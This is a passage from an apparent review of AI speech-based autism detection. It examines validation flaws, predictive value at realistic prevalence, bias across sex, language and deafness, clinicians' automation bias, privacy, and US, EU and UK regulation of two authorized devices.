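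The recordings mentioned earlier, in which background noise and echo made it possible to tell the groups apart, came from a 2013 competition to classify children's speech. *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues* (Bone, Chaspari and colleagues, 2013) reported the problem, but researchers still use what appear to be the same recordings. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) lists a French collection of 2,542 clips from 99 children. The clips average about a second and a half and total just over an hour.

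A classifier may tell groups apart by room noise instead of speech. A simple check, which few teams run, is to repeat the analysis on the experimenter's speech from the same conversations. In *Atypical connectivity aids conversation in autism*, researchers did this with a classifier trained on participants' speech. Accuracy was 74% for the participants, but only 59% for the experimenter, a figure not distinguishable from chance. If room noise had separated the groups, accuracy should have been about as high for the experimenter. The study was too small to rule out a modest room effect.

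### Testing at another site

Many researchers estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide one dataset into parts, train a model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Every part comes from the same clinic, microphone and examiners, so cross-validation cannot show how accurate the model would be if these changed. Researchers can test that by external validation, which uses data from somewhere else.

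Onyango and colleagues cite a program that identified autism from 28 facts about a child's medical history and background. Its AUC was 0.895 during development and 0.790 in independent validation, so the chance that it would rank an autistic child below a non-autistic one doubled, from about 10% to 21%. A program that used speech could lose more accuracy, because its data would also depend on the recording conditions.

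### How common the faults are

Reviews of this research report different levels of accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-based models for autism spectrum disorder*, published in December 2025, pooled ten studies of various kinds of data and reported 91.8% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The ten studies supplied 59 model evaluations, so a team that tested many models on the same people could have counted several times. *Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?* (2024), which covered only speech, reported lower averages across 18 machine-learning studies, with 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It also reported no general attempt to replicate findings.

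Onyango and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2026 and concluded that they could not justify combining the results because the populations, data and tests differed too much. This is the sounder position, because an average of such different studies would not describe any particular clinic. They found 237 eligible reports but could analyse only 20 in detail. For many of the rest they had only the abstract, so they could not tell whether the researchers had kept training and test data apart. Many of their ratings are therefore "unclear" partly because they lacked the full papers, which may contain the missing details.

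The other reviews report the same weaknesses. Rakotomanana and Rouhafzay (2025), in *A Scoping Review of AI-Based Approaches for Detecting Autism Traits*, covered 158 studies of voice and behaviour. They found accuracies of up to 99% in controlled settings, but also small samples with too few girls and women. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* describes the datasets as typically small and from a single site. *Artificial intelligence for autism spectrum disorder* lists limited external validation, unrepresentative samples and a risk of overfitting, in which a program learns chance patterns in its training data.

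None of these autism reviews counts how many speech studies have each fault, but *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* does this for a neighbouring field. Of the 264 studies it examined, only 20 (7.6%) had tested their models on an independent group or dataset, and 162 had a sample too small for the model. The reviewers rated 98% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they counted a missing external test as a source of bias. Across diseases, *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2026) found a high risk of bias in many of 96 speech studies, especially in how researchers selected patients.

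Several standards address these faults. TRIPOD is a set of reporting guidelines for studies of prediction models, which include programs that predict a diagnosis. PROBAST is a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, and PROBAST+AI is its version for models that use regression or artificial intelligence. It asks about four things:

- participants: whether recruitment and exclusions produced a realistic group
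- predictors: how the researchers defined, processed and selected the features
- outcome: how they established who was autistic
- analysis: whether they handled missing data properly, kept test data separate and validated the model

A related tool, QUADAS-2, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy in general. Good reporting makes a study's faults visible but does not remove them. For example, a team could follow TRIPOD exactly and still report a test on only 12 children.

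### Positive predictive value and prevalence

Even an accurate measurement of sensitivity and specificity does not tell a clinician how likely a flagged person is to be autistic. That also depends on prevalence, the share of autistic people among those tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a program with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% screens 1,000 people, 3% of whom are autistic. It flags about 26 of the 30 autistic people. It also flags 15% of the other 970, or about 146 people. Only 26 of the 172 flagged people, or 15%, are autistic.

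The 3% is close to the CDC's 2025 estimate for eight-year-olds in the US, which was 1 in 31, or 3.2%. Rakotomanana and Rouhafzay cite a Canadian figure of 1 in 50 children and young people aged 1 to 17, or 2%. The table shows how the same program would perform at each rate.

| Share who are autistic | Correctly flagged per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
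| 2% (Canada) | 17 | 147 | 10% |
| 3% | 26 | 146 | 15% |
| 3.2% (United States) | 27 | 145 | 16% |
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 85% |

Many studies recruit similar numbers of autistic and non-autistic people, so their results resemble those in the last row. A school that used the same program to screen every pupil would get results like those in the first three rows.

More accurate programs help, but less than one might expect. With the pooled sensitivity of 91.8% and specificity of 90.7%, the positive predictive value at 3% prevalence would be only 23%. For half of the flagged people to be autistic, a program with a sensitivity of 85% would need a specificity of about 97.4%. Whether a lower proportion is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A short follow-up questionnaire would be a small burden for 146 families, but 146 unnecessary referrals would lengthen the queue for assessment.

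### Why a referral clinic is harder

The last row of the table seems to fit an autism clinic, where half or more of the patients may be autistic, but it assumes that specificity stays at 85%. Specificity may be lower in a clinic because the non-autistic patients are there for a problem someone noticed, which may affect how they talk. An anxious child may give one-word answers, a child with ADHD may interrupt or change the subject, and a child with a language disorder may hesitate and use odd wording.

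A study of a parent questionnaire shows how large the effect can be. *Why are only some children with autism spectrum disorder misclassified* (Lee, Altschuler and colleagues, 2023) tested the Social Communication Questionnaire, a 40-item checklist, on 187 children and adolescents at an autism clinic. Clinicians diagnosed 133 of them with autism. Of the other 54, 59% had ADHD, 50% an anxiety disorder and 19% a language disorder, and some had more than one.

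At the recommended cutoff, the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 59%. Its positive predictive value was 80%, but 71% of all the children were autistic, so being flagged raised a child's probability of being autistic only slightly. A negative result was even less reliable, since 57% of the children it cleared were autistic.

The non-autistic children whom the questionnaire wrongly flagged had more emotional and behavioural problems than the autistic children it correctly identified. The autistic children it missed had better social communication and everyday skills than those it identified. Lee and colleagues also describe a study of verbally fluent young people with various diagnoses, in which the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 84% but a specificity of only 13%.

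The questionnaire asks parents mostly about the past, so a speech program might do better or worse. If the program's specificity also fell to 59% while its sensitivity stayed at 85%, then among 1,000 patients, half of them autistic, it would correctly flag 425 and wrongly flag 205. Its positive predictive value would be 67% instead of 85%. The ADOS-2 produces many false positives in psychiatric clinics, so a program that copied its scores perfectly would too.

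### Girls and people who mask

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. ADOS-2 scores may be too high or too low for a group, and a program trained on those scores will reproduce the error. Or the program may introduce its own error even though the examiners scored the group correctly. Within each group, researchers can look for the first problem by comparing examiners' scores with independent diagnoses, and for the second by comparing the program's scores with the examiners'.

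Research on girls illustrates both. *Friend matters* (Cola, Yankowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 autistic girls with 76 autistic boys. The children were aged 6 to 15, and the two groups were similar in age, IQ and ADOS-2 scores. The researchers transcribed the interview parts of Module 3 on emotions, friendship, marriage and loneliness, which lasted about 22 minutes. Software then counted words that refer to other people, such as "everyone" or "them".

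| Words per 1,000 | Autistic girls | Autistic boys |
|---|---|---|
| All social words | 127 | 111 |
| Words about friends | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Words about family | 8.9 | 8.3 |

The differences in social words and friend words were statistically significant, but the difference in family words was not. In a smaller group of 34 non-autistic children, girls again used more social words than boys. The autistic girls may have been copying their friends, or been more aware of friendship because they found it difficult, so talking about friends does not show that they got on well with them.

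Across all the autistic children, those who used fewer social words tended to have higher Social Affect scores, meaning more social difficulty. A program trained mostly on boys might learn to treat frequent social words as evidence against autism, and would then score too low the many autistic girls who use such words often. The clinicians did not make this mistake, since they gave the girls about the same scores as the boys.

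When the researchers analysed the sexes separately, social words predicted Social Affect scores in boys but not in girls. However, the estimated effects were in the same direction (−0.005 for boys and −0.003 for girls), and the estimate from only 25 girls was too imprecise to show that the effects differed.

*Friend matters* cannot settle whether the ADOS-2 underestimates girls' difficulties, because the researchers chose girls and boys with similar ADOS-2 scores. If examiners score girls too low, the girls in the study had greater difficulties than the boys they were matched with. Two facts hint at this. The sample used to develop the ADOS-2 was mostly male, and parents rated the girls as having more social difficulties than the boys on a questionnaire that compares each child with others of the same sex. Another explanation is that girls must have more obvious problems before anyone refers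 them for assessment, in which case the ADOS-2 scores could be correct.

Voice programs have had even less testing on girls. *Vocal markers of autism* left girls out of its main analysis because the data included so few, with only five autistic girls in the American recordings. Exploratory tests suggested that the models did not carry over well to female voices.

Some autistic people of either sex mask their traits, which can lower their ADOS-2 scores. *Assessment of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Deaf Adults with Intellectual Disability* notes that the instrument's accuracy is less well established in people who mask. A program could add to the problem by counting polite questions as evidence of social ease, while an examiner might notice that the questions sound rehearsed or that the person does not listen to the answers. None of the speech programs described so far comes with published error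 rates for people who mask. Cola and colleagues point out that other researchers have criticized studies of masking for inconsistent definitions and imprecise measures, so it would be hard to design a test of how well the programs score people who mask.

### Language, dialect and ethnicity

Speech programs often fail when the language changes. The tests on Danish and English and on Finnish, French and Slovak showed that, on a language it was not trained on, a classifier may do no better than giving every speaker the same answer. Rhythm may be an exception, according to *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism* (Lau, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the English and Cantonese study mentioned earlier. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that dialect, background noise and microphone position also alter acoustic measures.

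Automated scoring may misjudge bilingual people in several ways. Suppose a girl who speaks Polish at home and English at school says, "We made a walk in the forest," translating a Polish phrase word for word. An examiner who knows her background should not count this as idiosyncratic language, but a model given only the transcript might. If she pauses to find an English word, a program that measures hesitation could count the pause too. Examiners can make the same errors if they don't know which languages a child speaks. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because researchers often exclude bilingual people or do not report their results separately. Cola and colleagues, for example, excluded children whose primary language was not English.

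*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-based models* reports somewhat different results for studies of Arab participants, with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 87.6%. Ethnicity or language did not necessarily cause the difference, because those studies may also have used different data, methods and comparison groups.

There is even less evidence on ethnicity within one country. Of the 101 autistic children in *Friend matters*, 84 were white and only six were Black, so the study could not have detected a difference between ethnic groups. A speech recognizer that makes more errors with one group's dialect would give the scoring program worse transcripts for that group, even if the examiners had scored everyone fairly. To detect this problem, researchers would need to report transcription and scoring errors for each group. Testing for bias in the examiners' own scores is a separate task that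 requires independent diagnoses and enough people from each group with similar levels of difficulty.

### Deaf people and people with little speech

Deafness and autism can look alike for unrelated reasons. *Adapting and validating the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule Version 2* explains that a profoundly deaf child in a hearing family may have access to neither speech nor sign. Such a child may be late in learning how conversation works, how to guess what others feel and how to keep friends, which may suggest autism. Clinicians can also wrongly attribute autistic behaviour to deafness.

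The standard ADOS-2 was not designed for deaf people, so this bias begins with the instrument. To adapt it for deaf children, 35 experts from the UK, Australia and the US reviewed every activity and item. The researchers then had the examiner's scripts translated into British Sign Language and back into English to check the meaning. They also avoided a common weakness in ADOS-2 studies by ensuring that, for 118 children, the diagnosing clinicians and the ADOS-2 examiners did not know each other's results.

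The version for deaf adults with intellectual disability shows how much the scoring has to change. To score speech abnormalities, examiners look at the size and position of signs and how fluently the person signs. Invented signs and unusual palm orientations can count as idiosyncratic language. Sign languages use facial expressions for grammar, such as to mark a question, so examiners score only the expressions that show feeling.

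A program that works from audio would miss signing. If a deaf person speaks, the program might mistake the effects of hearing loss on pitch and rhythm for autism traits. *Use of the LENA Autism Screen with Children who are Deaf* reviewed research on automatic analysis of children's vocal sounds and found only eight suitable studies, two of which reported sensitivity and specificity.

People with little speech pose a different problem, because programs that score transcripts mostly rely on the ADOS-2 modules for fluent speakers. Measuring the sound of speech instead is not an easy substitute. *Vowel acoustic parameters in speech assessment and rehabilitation* finds no single acoustic profile across the autism spectrum and suggests that vowel measures may be more useful for describing subgroups and tracking progress than for diagnosis.

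Even among children who talk, transcripts are less accurate for those with more marked autism, as the ADOS-2 recordings showed. *Use of Automation Technologies* describes a larger gap in a classroom study, where Whisper's median word error rate was about 5% for children with mild autism and 23% for those with moderate autism. Most of this error comes from the automated transcription, because an examiner in the room could have asked the child to repeat a word or worked it out from context.

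### What larger and more varied data can repair

Developers reply that many of these failures come from a shortage of data. *Use of Automation Technologies* calls for worldwide data sharing that protects privacy, and *Vocal markers of autism* recommends combining datasets from different studies. In *The Noor Project*, Al Futaisi, Schuller and colleagues (2025) instead adapt models already trained on other speech, which reduces the amount of autism data needed, and try to make the results fair across groups. But they have only two small datasets, so there are few people in any group to check fairness on.

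A larger sample makes estimates more precise and makes a program less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. But the added data must bring something new. In *Vocal markers*, training on four-fifths of the participants instead of two-thirds brought no reliable improvement.

Collecting more data makes an easy comparison harder only if researchers recruit different kinds of people. Chen and colleagues did this for ASDchat, whose participants also included people with ADHD, intellectual disability, Down syndrome, and visual or hearing impairment. This is a large improvement on most earlier samples. However, ASDchat's high AUC came from separating autistic from typically developing children. Autistic children may also be easier to tell apart from children with Down syndrome than from fluent children with anxiety, so results for each condition would be more useful to a clinic than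 one figure for the whole group.

Collecting more data does not correct a study that has the same person in the training and test sets, or that chooses its model using the test results. It would only make the inflated accuracy look more certain. Researchers can easily fix these faults with the data they already have.

Differences in recording conditions are harder to deal with. A program trained on recordings from many rooms can learn to ignore the room, but only if each site records both autistic and non-autistic people. If the autistic people are recorded in hospitals and the others in schools, adding more hospitals and schools may make the program rely more on the difference between the two settings. Simply pooling existing data may also lower accuracy. When Kakouros and Myllylä trained one model on all three languages, its accuracy was 61%, while separate models for each language had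 a combined accuracy of about 68%, weighted by the amount of speech. Autistic children had produced 62% of the speech, so a program that always answered "autistic" would have done as well as the pooled model.

Large collections make external validation easier because researchers can keep whole sites out of training and test the program on them. They can repeat the test for each condition and language. If accuracy holds at most sites but falls at one, the team can look for the cause before a clinic there starts using the program.

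More recordings of girls, bilingual speakers and ethnic minorities can reduce the errors that the program adds, but not the errors already in the examiners' scores. If examiners give autistic girls a 0 for conversation when they should give a 1, 10,000 more recordings of girls scored the same way will train the program to repeat the mistake more consistently. Correcting it would take better reference scores, for example from clinicians who also know how each girl gets on at school and at home.

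## Clinical safety, consent and regulation

The harm from a wrong score depends on how people use it. An examiner who notices that a program has miscoded one item can correct it in seconds. But if a service uses the program to decide who gets an assessment, a child with a falsely low score may never be assessed.

### What a wrong result can cost

The most likely harm to an autistic person from a false negative is a delayed diagnosis. In 2022, Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears digital tool to help diagnose autism in children* put the median age of diagnosis at four or five, although signs can appear in the first 18 months. It reported longer delays for girls and for children from low-income and nonwhite families. A program that underrates girls' difficulties would delay their diagnoses further.

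Some people get a different diagnosis before their autism is diagnosed. In a 2024 study, Kentrou and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 autistic adults in the Netherlands. About a quarter said they had earlier received a psychiatric diagnosis they considered mistaken, most often a personality disorder. These are the adults' own judgements, and some may have had both conditions.

A child who correctly scores low for autism may still have hearing loss or a language disorder. Parents who are told only that the autism score was normal may stop looking for the cause of their child's difficulties.

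A false positive worries a family, takes up their time and often costs them money. It can also hide the real problem. If a girl says little because she has selective mutism, an autism label may lead to a social skills group when she needs treatment for anxiety.

In 2016, Blumberg and colleagues estimated from a US survey of parents that 13% of children who had ever had an autism diagnosis no longer had one. The parents of about three-quarters of these children attributed the change to new information. This is only indirect evidence of misdiagnosis, since some children's behaviour changes and parents may not know why a clinician revised a diagnosis. The survey did not involve AI, and no published study appears to have followed people whom a speech program misclassified.

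### When clinicians defer to the machine

Most developers propose that a clinician check the program's output. That protects patients only if the clinician notices the errors. Clinicians may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

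| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns show ratings the radiologists made with a suggestion, so the differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

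An error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) is high for a finished product, but not for ADOS-2 scoring by language models. In Lin and colleagues' study of hour-long transcripts, the best method that worked directly from the transcript gave a different code from the clinician 55% of the time.

Other experiments also found that faulty AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds) and wrong advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomized study in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

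Such errors have also harmed real patients. In one study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients got drugs they did not need.

Training in AI use may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which trained physicians could consult a language model whose advice was either error-free or sometimes wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports significant automation bias in what appears to be the same trial.

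### Fluent reasons and inattentive examiners

The reasons a model gives for a code are more text from the same model and, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, usually fit the code even when it is wrong, so they may not make the code easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping* cites evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Fluent language might make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that tested this directly.

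Examiners are also more likely to defer to a machine's output when it is hard to check. An examiner can quickly replay a quoted phrase, but she would have to listen to most of the session again to check a claim that a child "rarely built on the examiner's remarks".

The program may also change the session. An examiner who expects software to code the conversation may stop listening for remarks to follow up. If a boy mentions that his grandmother keeps bees and the examiner doesn't follow it up, the boy loses a chance to show that he can build on a topic. The recording then contains less evidence for the examiner or the software to score. *The unintended negative consequences* uses the term "omission error" for cases where a psychologist fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to. No published study appears to have compared how much examiners observe during ADOS-2 sessions with and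 without automated scoring.

Medical Economics reports that endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies became less proficient. It also describes experts overriding good advice because they distrust algorithms. About 75% of studies on the subject found such distrust. In one randomized study cited by *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Researchers therefore have to test clinicians and programs together, because a program's accuracy doesn't show how accurate a clinician will be with its help.

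The simplest safeguard is for the examiner to record her own codes before she sees the program's. If the codes differ, she can then replay part of the session. This removes most of the time saving, but it gives the clinic a running record of how often she and the program disagree.

### Recordings of children

An ADOS-2 recording contains an identifiable voice, often a child's, talking about loneliness, friends and family. Deleting names from the transcript makes the speaker harder to identify, but the speaker may also mention a street, a teacher or a parent's job. Unusual phrases can identify someone too. A classmate might recognize a boy who ends his sentences with "terms and conditions apply", but deleting that phrase would remove evidence a program needs to score stereotyped language.

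Many systems send recordings or transcripts to an outside company. Hu and colleagues, for example, used Google's software to transcribe interviews. Lin and colleagues instead ran their language model on their own servers. Local processing keeps the data inside the clinic. According to *Local Deployment*, a clinic can also build checks into such a system, such as requiring a clinician to acknowledge an output before anyone acts on it. But the clinic may have to accept a smaller model, and it still has to protect its own servers.

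Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, health information is a special category that an organisation may process only on specified grounds. In the US, a clinic covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, needs a contract with any company that handles patients' information on its behalf. HIPAA generally doesn't cover an app that a parent downloads independently.

A clinic should ask for separate consent to record an autism assessment, to score the recording by machine, and to keep it for research or product training, because consent to the assessment does not cover everything a company might do with the recording. A person who refuses either of the last two should keep their place on the waiting list.

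If a family withdraws consent, the clinic can delete the child's file, but a developer cannot easily remove the file's effect on a model already trained on it. A parent may also agree to share a seven-year-old's recording, and the child may object at 17, so the clinic needs a way to contact participants again and to trace where copies have gone.

### Scoring people without their knowledge

A program that needs only a recording can be used outside a clinic. An employer could run it on video interviews, a school on online lessons, or an insurer on customer calls, and the speaker might never know. Since most people are not autistic, even a fairly accurate program would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. It could also harm those it classified correctly by revealing something they had chosen to keep private.

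Medical device law offers weak protection here because it generally applies only to products intended for a medical purpose. A company could call much the same software a "communication score" and sell it for recruitment.

Other laws cover part of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Act* summarizes the EU's main AI law, which bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and classes many hiring and education tools as high-risk. The law's high-risk list also includes systems that set prices or assess risk for life and health insurance. The ban on emotion recognition may not apply to a program that only infers whether someone is autistic, because autism is not an emotion.

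The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from giving medical examinations before a job offer, and a test designed to detect autism would probably count as one. British equality law restricts health questions at the same stage and prohibits discrimination against disabled applicants. Rejected applicants would find it difficult to use these rights against covert scoring, because they have no reason to suspect it.

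### Autistic people's objections

The ADOS-2 and the programs that copy it describe speech in terms of abnormality. Many autistic people object to treating their differences as deficits. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both contribute to the failure. He called this the double empathy problem.

If that is right, a conversation score partly reflects how well the two speakers are matched. A boy who gives short answers to an examiner might talk freely to an autistic friend who shares his interest in lifts.

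Experimental support for the idea is mixed. Crompton and colleagues (2020) had groups of adults pass a story from person to person. The story lost more detail in mixed groups than in all-autistic or all-non-autistic groups. The team repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported in 2025 that the three kinds of group did about equally well. The later study still counts against the assumption that autistic people are generally poor at passing on information.

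Defenders of the ADOS-2 can argue that it has to describe difficulties because access to support often depends on a diagnosis, but a clinic can report the same observation in different ways. For example, "He often quotes films, and his friends enjoy it" gives a family more information than a score of 2 for stereotyped language.

There is much less evidence on how autistic people feel about a machine assessing them, so developers would have to ask them. Some might find a program less tiring to talk to than a stranger, while others might resent having their way of speaking reduced to a list of faults. It would also help to let people read and correct their own transcripts, since the speaker is most likely to know that "gas movies" was a transcription error.

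### The US rules and two authorized devices

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to help diagnose a medical condition. An order published in December 2022 formally placed diagnosis aids for autism in children in class II, the FDA's middle risk category (FDA, 2022). A manufacturer must test such a device against a reference diagnosis, report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, explain how the cutoffs were chosen, and state on the label that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

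FDA's public device database, *TPLC*, lists only two companies for this class: Cognoa, which makes Canvas Dx, and EarliTec, which makes EarliPoint. Neither device scores conversational language. The class covers only children, so a program that scored adults in Module 4 would need a different legal route.

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 to 72 months. According to The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns*, a parent uploads two videos and fills out a questionnaire, and a clinician completes another. Analysts answer questions about the videos, and an algorithm combines the three sets of answers into a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

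EarliPoint tracks where a child looks while watching videos of social scenes. The FDA extended its age range in March 2026 to cover children from 16 to 95 months, according to Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, a copy of the agency's records. The software produces a score, usually between −30 and +30. A score of 0 or below is consistent with autism, a score above 3 is not, and anything between is borderline.

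The table shows what happened to all the children in the trials. The total for Canvas Dx comes from Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, and the other Canvas Dx counts are calculated from percentages published by the FDA (2025).

| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trials | 425 | 1,064 |
| Result matched the clinicians' diagnosis | 119 | 546 |
| Result contradicted it | 16 | 130 |
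| Indeterminate or borderline | 290 | 136 |
| Left out because clinicians were uncertain | – | 252 |
| Published sensitivity | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| Published specificity | 78.9% | 81.3% |

Canvas Dx gave a definite answer for only 31.8% of the children. Those answers were useful, particularly the negative ones, since only one of the 57 negative answers was wrong. But a clinic that bought the device to shorten its waiting list would still have had to assess the other 68% itself.

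EarliPoint's published figures exclude borderline results and children whose diagnosis the clinicians doubted. Counting the borderline results as negative lowers sensitivity to 69.0% and raises specificity to 84.9%. In the first trial, sensitivity was 71% and specificity 80.7% for Innolitics' 475 evaluable toddlers, including those with doubtful diagnoses, compared with 78.0% and 85.4% for the 335 whose diagnosis was certain.

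Likelihood ratios make the three EarliPoint outputs easier to interpret:

odds of autism after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratios were 4.58 for a positive result, 0.72 for a borderline one and 0.26 for a negative one. If half the children at a clinic are autistic, the odds before the test are 1, so a positive result raises the probability of autism to 82% and a negative one lowers it to 21%. A borderline result lowers it only to 42%, which is little help to a clinician, and the child still needs the assessment the clinic would have done without the test.

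Neither device depended on transcribing a conversation, but both had difficulty with many of the children they were meant to help. They also compete with simpler tools. In The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies*, the paediatrician Lonnie Zwaigenbaum says that established tests such as the ADOS Toddler Module show better results than EarliPoint.

Canvas Dx entered the market through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices. The researcher Matthew Goodwin warned in The Transmitter against confusing De Novo authorization with full FDA approval. In one policy, the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan classes Canvas Dx as investigational despite its authorization.

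The software can also change after authorization. In April 2025 the FDA accepted a plan that lets Cognoa retrain its algorithm, adjust its thresholds and add certain questions without a new application, provided it follows agreed test procedures. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that submission. Such plans allow improvements to reach patients sooner, but accuracy figures then apply only to the version tested.

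It is less clear how the FDA would treat a language model that scores transcripts. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A list of timestamped quotations might help a developer meet that condition, but an unexplained code would not. Software that analyses pitch or other signals would have more difficulty qualifying for the exemption. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that US health officials were still considering rules for generative AI devices in August 2026. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

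### The EU rules

In the EU, software intended for diagnosis is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). If it provides information for diagnostic decisions, it usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI devices that need assessment by a notified body also count as high-risk under the AI Act. Their makers must meet the Act's rules on data quality, human oversight, logging and accuracy as well as the requirements of the MDR.

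Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July. The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026:

- 2 February 2025: the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect
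- 2 December 2027: rules begin for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education
- 2 August 2028: rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices

An autism scoring program already on sale in December 2026 has to meet the MDR now. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not automatically apply to it in August 2028, because the Act exempts systems that are on the market before then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Most of the technical standards that would help makers meet the high-risk rules are unfinished, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

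The MDR may change as well. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal, but in September 2026 Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, described the debate as still open.

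### The UK rules

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In Great Britain, diagnostic software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The 2002 regulations are based on older EU directives that put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers could certify their own products. The MHRA has proposed stricter classes, so a clinic should check which class a product is in and who assessed it.

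A safety standard requires NHS organisations to manage the clinical risks of software they introduce and to name a clinical safety officer. UK data protection law restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, especially when they depend on health data. A triage program might break this law if it moved people down a waiting list and a manager approved the list without reading it.

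### What a clinic should ask

Before a clinic uses any program that scores speech, it should get written answers to these questions:

- What is the product's authorized purpose, and does it cover our patients' ages, languages and levels of speech?
- What happened to everyone in the trial, including people with no result or an uncertain diagnosis?
- Which version produced those figures, and will the supplier tell us before it changes?
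- Where do the recordings go, who can hear them, and may anyone use them to train a model?
- Can patients read the transcript, correct it and challenge the score?
- Who will review errors, and who can switch the program off?

The other questions depend on the use.

| Use | What to ask | When not to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Of every 100 people it flags here, how many will be autistic? Who will see them, and how soon? | The service has no capacity to follow up those it flags, or would treat a low score as ruling out autism |
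| Triage | How accurate is it among people already referred, including those with ADHD, anxiety or language disorder? | A low score could remove someone from the queue, or nobody will fully assess a random sample of low scorers |
| Coding items | Does it agree with two trained examiners as well as they agree with each other, on each item? How many planted errors do our examiners catch? | Examiners see its codes before recording their own, or checking takes longer than it saves |
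| Measuring change | How much does the score vary when the same person repeats the task within a few weeks? Do families notice the changes it detects? | The supplier may update the program between the first and last recordings |
| Diagnosis | What history, observation and medical information will the clinician weigh alongside the result? | The result would decide the diagnosis by itself |
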